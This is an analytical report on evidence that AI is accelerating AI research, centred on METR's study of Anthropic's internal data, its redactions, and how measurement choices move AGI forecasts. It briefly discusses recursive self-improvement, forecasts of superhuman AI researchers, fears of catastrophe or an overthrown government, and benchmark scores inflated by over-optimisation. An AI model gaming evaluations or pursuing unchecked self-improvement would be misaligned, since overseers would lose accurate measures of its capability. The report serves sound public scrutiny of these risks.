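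In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues applied the approach to AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. This fits the view of OpenAI's staff that agents are weaker at judging research than at carrying it out. However, two questions are too few to give a success rate. It would also help to know how often the same authors would reject work by a capable human newcomer, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human code that their own projects had already accepted.

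## The outside study of faster progress at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause. Outsiders can usually test only the models a company releases. They can't see how much computing power and staff time went into each model.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though the team had some disagreements.

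METR had reasons to expect less acceleration, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. A marked acceleration would probably need a large increase in something else. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

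### What METR could examine

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff in different teams. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data and doing some of the analysis. In a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

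METR therefore depended on Anthropic's data and partly on its help in interpreting them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research.

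In May, however, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

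### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before it

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (dprkay, 2026), gives the later trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is an overall judgement that also draws on evidence other than the index.

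A ratio of two slopes depends on where the second one starts. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, apart from a single 6-point jump in April 2026. The apparent acceleration up to October 2026 then depends on the date chosen as the start of the second slope.

| Measured from | Points gained by October 2026 | Points a year | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 21 | 21 | 1.4 times |
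| Just before the jump | 13.5 | 27 | 1.8 times |
| Just after the jump | 7.5 | 15 | no faster |

Anthropic's record includes something like that jump. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the old trend, and Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, previously the company's largest. METR argues that a jump is not the whole explanation. dprkay had Claude redraw the chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points quite well. If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, the new one would be about 25 instead of 29. Both versions include a lasting acceleration, but in dprkay's, part of the past year's gain was a single event that may not happen again.

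Nobody outside Anthropic can test the models behind the newest points on the chart. Anthropic gave METR the scores for Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, The Indian Express reports. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, thezvi notes, but that argument fails once the internal models are included. By dprkay's reading, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points more than public models of the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Much of the additional evidence therefore probably comes from Model 4.

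METR also considers whether Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be only 1.45 times the normal pace. Anthropic's pace before October 2025 does not look slow compared with the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the industry's best models after April 2024. But the two indices contain different tests, so their points may not be equivalent.

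In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agentic tasks, while hard mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He thinks Anthropic's mix is more useful for spotting the start of self-improvement, because AI research consists largely of such work. The same mix makes the index a poorer guide to progress in other occupations.

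The tasks in Anthropic's index also have to be easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to work that a program or language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and METR does not claim that messier abilities have improved twice as fast. However, METR also found signs that growth in the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects.

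The acceleration figure of 1.9 would be distorted only if over-optimisation had increased faster since October 2025 than before. Ho and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks that developers tune for were about 3 ECI points too high, though this gap could have been chance. If Anthropic's scores had become inflated by that much entirely within the past year, and the scales are comparable, removing the inflation would lower the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.7. The inflation would have to be several times larger to explain all of the acceleration.

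### Anthropic's changing estimates

Anthropic had published lower estimates earlier in the year. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa adds that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private version.

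Developers publish a system card with each new model to describe its abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and so did not claim a sustained doubling, according to thezvi. The estimate rose to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

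The steady rise from 1.5 to 1.9 is better evidence that a few new models can quickly change an estimate based on a single year than that research sped up between September and November. Each estimate used more data than the one before, and the last included models that the earlier ones did not. All three also fall within METR's confidence interval.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. Its rough estimate is 80%, which it calls very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

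If research has accelerated by a factor of two, from a pace of 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes research about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated the same figure from the study. This calculation assumes that AI contributed little to the earlier pace.

| Total acceleration | AI's share of the increase | Speed-up due to AI |
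|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 51% | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.1 times |

METR's firmer statement, that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, would be true for any share above half. If the share were 51%, AI would be speeding up research by only a third, which is close to the top of Greenblatt's forecast.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In May it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's randomised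 trial is another reason for caution, because the programmers in it believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

The polls could still be compatible with a doubling. Suppose half the time needed to produce a better model goes on steps that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole process takes 54% of the original time and runs about 1.8 times as fast. With a sixfold gain it would run 1.7 times as fast, so staff might report twice the gain with hardly any change in the company's speed.

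Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with METR that AI is speeding up the company's research, but writes that it is hard to say how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, but METR saw some signs that work AI does entirely by itself would soon play a larger role.

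### Spending, other inputs and catching up

Growing compute is the most obvious alternative explanation. METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of its work, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing quickly, but METR's point is that this growth did not speed up. Steady growth can help explain why models kept improving, but not why they began to improve faster.

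According to Naam's summary, the economists Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding does not necessarily contradict METR, because inputs include spending on researchers, data, compute for small experiments, and AI agents, as well as training compute.

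A simple model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that

research pace = √(effective labour × experiment compute)

where effective labour is the number of researchers multiplied by how much AI raises each one's output. If staff and experiment compute are unchanged, AI has to make each researcher four times as productive to double the pace. But if a company has twice the experiment compute and 1.4 times the staff, AI only has to raise each researcher's output 1.4 times. In that second case AI alone would have made research just 1.2 times as fast. Training compute could follow its old trend in both.

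METR also looked at headcount and still credits AI with most of the change, but it did not publish the evidence that would let outsiders choose between cases like these. Part of the dispute may be about accounting. When Anthropic pays for more computing power to run AI agents, an economist can count the money as an additional input, while METR counts the result as a contribution from AI. Both descriptions can be true, but they lead to different expectations, because a speed-up that depends on ever more spending will fade when the budget stops growing, even if AI does the work.

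Naam offers another explanation, which is that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, and its scores then rise faster than the frontier. This partly fits the history, in which a Claude model set the record on Epoch's index in June 2024, OpenAI models later held it, and Claude Fable 5 had retaken it by July 2026.

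Catching up is unlikely to explain all of METR's result. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year and Anthropic by 29, catching up could explain the whole difference only if Anthropic had started 14 points, or almost a year, behind. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a longer time horizon on METR's tasks than GPT-5, released in August. Anthropic was therefore not a year behind in programming, which its index probably emphasises. A smaller gap could still account for part of the acceleration.

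Epoch's public index gives the doubters some support for now, since its frontier has risen at about the same pace since late 2024. Anthropic's unreleased models could explain the difference. If so, the company's coming releases should rise above the old trend, by about 14 points after a year at the pace on METR's chart. If they don't, either the acceleration was temporary or the AECI measures a narrower kind of progress.

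### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Outsiders can therefore read the main score trend and METR's conclusions but cannot redo the argument that connects them. They cannot confirm that growth in training compute stayed on its old path or test the 80% estimate. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Publishing everything might not have settled these matters, because METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure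 how to combine it. But other specialists could then have offered their own interpretations. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he defends them. He says the details are commercially sensitive and that explaining what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to hide a training method but a weaker one for hiding broad totals, such as whether compute growth changed, though a competitor might learn something from those too.

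Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and contrasts it with OpenAI, which published success rates from its own research. thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the study at all, but wants the US Congress to obtain the full report. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against the limits in its safety policy.

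### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research once, it won't necessarily do so again. Self-improvement keeps accelerating only if each generation of models speeds up research by more than the added difficulty of the next generation slows it down. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

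| Gain in research speed with each generation | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

In the first row, progress slows even though AI speeds up every generation. In the last row, each generation arrives sooner than the one before until something else, such as the time needed to build data centres, limits the pace. Growing budgets can also keep the pace steady or raise it for a while when the gains from AI are too small to do so alone.

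METR's figure of 1.9 cannot be used to determine which row applies to Anthropic, because it combines the effects of better tools, harder problems and larger budgets over a single year. To estimate the strength of the feedback loop, researchers would need to know how much each new model speeds up research when other inputs stay the same. Naam has estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

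METR takes the possibility more seriously. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and no evidence of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in the second finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but development could accelerate further by default.

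## How the choice of measure changes forecasts

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and the goal, then multiplies by the time each doubling takes:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(goal / present horizon)

The next table does this for a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. It uses three starting points. The first two are METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which are at least 16 hours at 50% success and, as Naam reads the chart, 4 hours at 80%. The third is Naam's estimate of 16 minutes at 80% for agents working inside OpenAI. The doubling times are METR's for models released since 2024, since 2023 and since 2019. The dates are counted from Mythos's release in April 2026 in the first two rows and from October 2026 in the last.

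| Starting point | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 301 days (February 2027) | 443 days (June 2027) | 663 days (January 2028) |
| 4 hours, 80% success | 479 days (July 2027) | 705 days (March 2028) | 1,055 days (February 2029) |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, OpenAI's own work | 827 days (January 2029) | 1,217 days (February 2030) | 1,821 days (October 2031) |

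A forecaster could predict that AI will complete month-long tasks in early 2027 or not until late 2031, depending on which published figures they use. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds two doublings of task length, which take between six and thirteen months. Switching from METR's tasks to OpenAI's own work adds almost four more doublings.

All nine results assume that the doubling time stays constant and is the same for every success rate and every kind of work. Forecasters disagree about whether it will stay constant. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Others expect each doubling to take less time than the last.

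The bottom row is especially doubtful because it applies a benchmark's growth rate to OpenAI's work. OpenAI's own success rates imply a much slower pace, which would put the month-long task 18 years away. But changing one of those rates by three percentage points cuts that to four and a half years, so the estimate is too sensitive to support a date.

The kind of task matters as much as the success rate. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. He thinks it is two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. For a METR horizon of 16 hours, these estimates imply 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and 5 to 8 hours on the company tasks. The first horizon is already longer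 than a month of work, while the second would have to double more than four times to reach a month.

This would cause trouble for any policy tied to such a milestone. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. Greenblatt estimates that AI can already do this when the results are easy to check, but is still some way from doing it for other projects.

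Capability indices give another growth rate. Naam's rule is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Epoch AI's frontier trend of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 130 days. The 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index would imply one every 63 days, though this figure could be badly off because the two scales may not be equivalent. Switching from Epoch AI's index to Anthropic's roughly halves the forecast doubling time without any new evidence about the models.

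### An audit of the public record

Extrapolating a trend by date assumes that whatever drove it will continue. A better forecast would relate the horizon to training compute, so it could account for changes in spending. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to build a forecast of this general kind and concluded that the public data could not support it.

His preprint covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 have openly available parameters and 27 are closed. All 35 open systems have estimates of training compute, but only 8 of the closed ones do, and none of the closed models he selected from 2026 does. METR's horizons cover 26 systems, all closed. Only 7 systems have both a compute estimate and a horizon.

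The line rests on seven points from a narrow period, and nobody chose them to represent the field. The missing data aren't random either, because companies decide what to disclose and disclose least about their most recent closed models. The line also can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, data or longer reasoning, because these all improved at the same time. The AI Futures Project expresses its model's milestones in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so it has to assume much of the relationship that Costa could not estimate.

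Costa also compared the horizons of seven models on both versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A model whose horizon was twice another's on the old version would have one about 2.3 times as long on the new version. Growth therefore looks about a fifth faster on the new version, although the models are the same. Dividing METR's old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to the 131 and 89 that METR published after the revision. The new tasks therefore probably account for nearly all of the apparent speed-up. The new version may still be more accurate, since it has more long tasks.

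Whether a new test preserves the old scale can depend on whether scores are compared as percentages, logarithms or log-odds. Costa took six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When he compared log-odds, as the ECI's formula does, the slope was 0.976, so the new test looked like a harder version of the old one with about the same spacing between models. The slope was 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% on one test and from 50% to 69% on another. Its log-odds rise by about 0.8 on each, but its gain in percentage points is almost twice as large on the second.

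Costa calculates that both comparisons are too small to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by less than about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models with scores on both versions, more than most evaluators are likely to rerun after an update.

His last finding is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The record includes 16 sources, but by a standard measure, the results are as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. A flaw shared by METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the record, and testing more models on the same tasks would not reveal it.

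That percentage depends heavily on what Costa chose to include. He calls his 62 systems an audit sample, not a census, and he selected them partly for the compute analysis he had planned. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for the capabilities index, and METR's share of a record like that would be tiny. But the concentration is real for long tasks, which forecasts of automated research mostly rely on.

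### Three revisions in one year

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in unusual detail, so readers can see how much of each came from the models and how much from the measurements. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

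By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier instead of later. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons: a new version of METR's test, results for new models, a shorter estimated doubling time, and Kokotajlo's reduction of the required time horizon from three years to one.

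As a simplified example of how much the last two changes matter, suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time saves 19 months and the easier requirement only 6. Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved by about a year and a half, because the full model does more than multiply the number of doublings by the doubling time. The doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and to 4.5 in Lifland's. That is close to the difference between METR's old and new versions, which give 5.4 and 4.3 months for models since 2023. The forecasters also had other reasons for the change, including strong results from new models, but much of it could have come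 from METR replacing some tasks.

In its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project conceded that horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The group added two measures. One was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which it preferred, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

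Its simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The goal is clearer than in a forecast based on horizons, but the starting point is much less certain. The next table changes only the present uplift.

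| Present uplift | Source | Months to a 20-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's second trial with programmers | 44 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 24 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

Kokotajlo treats the trial's figure as roughly a lower bound because programmers held back some tasks. The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first number is a median among 30 heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo argues that bias in self-reports would not distort the growth rate unless the bias had grown. That is correct, but changes in the respondents and the averaging method can have the same effect.

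Forecasts based on horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method and all three methods use the same model of effective compute. The group acknowledges that it may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results while choosing.

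### Forecasts after METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November study moved Lifland and colleagues' forecast dates much further than either earlier update. The group used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large in November. Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher has moved from around 2030 to 2027. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

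The new dates come from several methods:

| What the forecasters extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

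Research taste is skill in choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. It is hard to test. The group's estimates draw partly on preliminary work by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with verifiable answers. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, mostly credited people with the main ideas behind their newest models. If AI has better taste on problems with verifiable answers than on open ones, these dates are too early.

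Most of the methods also rely on measurements from Anthropic, so their agreement is weak evidence against errors that run through the company's data. The earliest date assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. Lifland and colleagues produced that date by keeping only the runs of their old model that matched the figure, which were unusually fast. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

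Their surprise could mean that the old model was wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or both. Suppose we start with the model's 4% as the probability that the speed-up is real, and that a study like METR's would report such a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability that it is real would then be 25%. Someone who distrusts the old model should start with a higher probability and end up more convinced. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one, so it is unclear how much to discount its 4%.

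Other forecasters responded less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat the fast case as the default. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophic disaster or an overthrown government within six months. The article calls that fear an outlier and reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think such dangers are a few years away.

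Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, also reads it as showing that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The company said in its share-sale filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's central estimate is so close to a doubling that the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

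### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect the views of many more people, but their questions cover different events. In the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues say the gap arises partly because the second question requires economic deployment. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job. The size of the gap therefore suggests that many answers did not reflect settled beliefs about a date.

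Small changes in wording have large effects on forecasts, even when the event stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that different phrasings can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. The median forecast for when machines will beat people at every task moved by a similar amount, 13 years earlier, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still evidence that opinions changed, because both surveys used the same question. But the answers predate reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

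Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has more up-to-date answers and more exact definitions. In late July 2026, its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires one system to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The second requires a system to pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car and score highly on programming problems and MMLU. The four-year gap reflects the harder conditions, including the robotics. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon automate office work, but that robots will lag behind, could give a late date for the second without contradiction.

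Exact definitions also tie a forecast to particular tests. If MMLU's answer key has mistakes or a model has trained on the test's questions, either fault can affect when Metaculus declares general AI.

Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. How much stronger depends on whether the forecasters relied on different evidence. If most of them revised their views after seeing the same METR chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart.

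### The record of past forecasts

Several graders have judged the AI 2027 scenario since it appeared in April 2025, and their verdicts depend mostly on what they compared.

| Grader | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Checking in on AI-2027*, autumn 2025 | Predictions for mid-2025 | About one month behind |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A mix of measures | 65% of the scenario's pace |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | A revised mix | 70 to 90% of its pace |
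| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Speed-up of research due to AI | Five months ahead |
| Naam, November 2026 | Length of tasks completed inside OpenAI | More than 100 times too high |

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Events had covered five months of the scenario in six months, a pace of 83%, well above the 65% that the scenario's writers estimated the next spring. Naam's hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or more than two years if each takes four months. A full tenfold correction for experts' speed would remove about half of that time, and the scenario's writers had allowed for such a difference.

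A pace below 100% doesn't mean that the writers' actual forecasts were too early, because they expected reality to fall somewhat behind the scenario. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when work on it began, but were earlier than the writers' medians by the time it came out.

The August grading averaged quite different measures. AI's effect on software research was far behind most of the others, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Three months later, METR's inside study put AI's contribution to research ahead of schedule. Some of that reversal may reflect real progress, but much of it probably came from replacing the group's own estimates with a new source of data. The group had also changed which measures it averaged in August, dropping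 old predictions such as the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

Some of the scenario's claims don't need benchmarks. The scenario predicted that China would bring its AI projects together and prioritise acquiring computing power by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project thinks this probably has not happened. The group calls its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error, at least on the survey it had chosen as the measure. But the scenario was about right that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by about six months. The group found a gap of about seven months using the ECI.

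Expert panels have often underestimated AI test scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions) to predict AI results by 2025. Its 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that specialists had given a 25% chance that models would score as high on MMLU as they did, and superforecasters 7.2%. Specialists had given an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

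The missed olympiad forecast is more informative than the missed MMLU forecast. Developers trained models on MMLU-style questions, which helped raise MMLU scores, so the panel may have underestimated test preparation as well as ability. The olympiad problems were new, so leaked answers cannot explain the medals. Greenblatt made a similar mistake about checkable work. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be only 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, rather than 20 times.

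Forecasts of AI's effect on real work, by contrast, have been too optimistic. Before METR's first trial with programmers, experts predicted that AI would cut task times by nearly 40%, but tasks took longer with AI. Naam's comparison inside OpenAI is weaker evidence of the same error. These few cases are the ones people chose to write about, so they can't establish a general rule. They do show that a forecaster's record on benchmarks can be a poor guide to their accuracy about real work.

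Other predictions are too vague to grade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for forecasting "powerful AI" by early 2027, but has to supply a testable definition before judging the forecast unlikely to come true. The company had set no intermediate milestones that would show whether it was on course.

The AI Futures Project's definitions are clearer, but since August its dates have applied only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

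### Why a good grade can mislead

When graders use benchmarks, over-optimisation affects the grade as well as the forecast. Suppose a scenario predicts that a coding score will rise from 40% to 80% in a year, and it rises to 70%. Progress was then 75% of the predicted pace. But if 10 of the 30 points gained came from familiarity with the test, ability rose by only 20 points, which is 50% of the predicted pace. The forecaster may have predicted the score quite accurately but misjudged the ability that matters for automated research.

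Faulty tests can also make a good forecast look wrong. A model that solves every other task in SWE-bench Verified could still score only 83.6% because of the faulty ones, and a forecast of 85% would then be marked wrong. When evaluators replace a test partway through the forecast period, the grader also has to choose between the old version and the new one. With METR's two versions, that choice alone changes the measured growth rate by about a fifth.

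The grade also depends on the weight given to each measure. In a hypothetical scorecard, progress is at 90% of the predicted pace on three benchmarks and 30% on one measure of real work. The unweighted average is 75%, but giving real work half the total weight lowers it to 60%. Kokotajlo considered the same two paces in August and calculated that 75% would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027 and 60% would bring one in early 2028.

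Better grading would require forecasters to choose the measures, test versions and weights in advance, and to include some outcomes that developers can't train for. Costa also wants them to state the exact model, tools and budget, and to check the forecasting method against past data. Sarma and colleagues want organisations other than the AI companies to compare influential models' predictions with what happens. Few long-range forecasts have come due, so even an independent grader would have little to assess yet.
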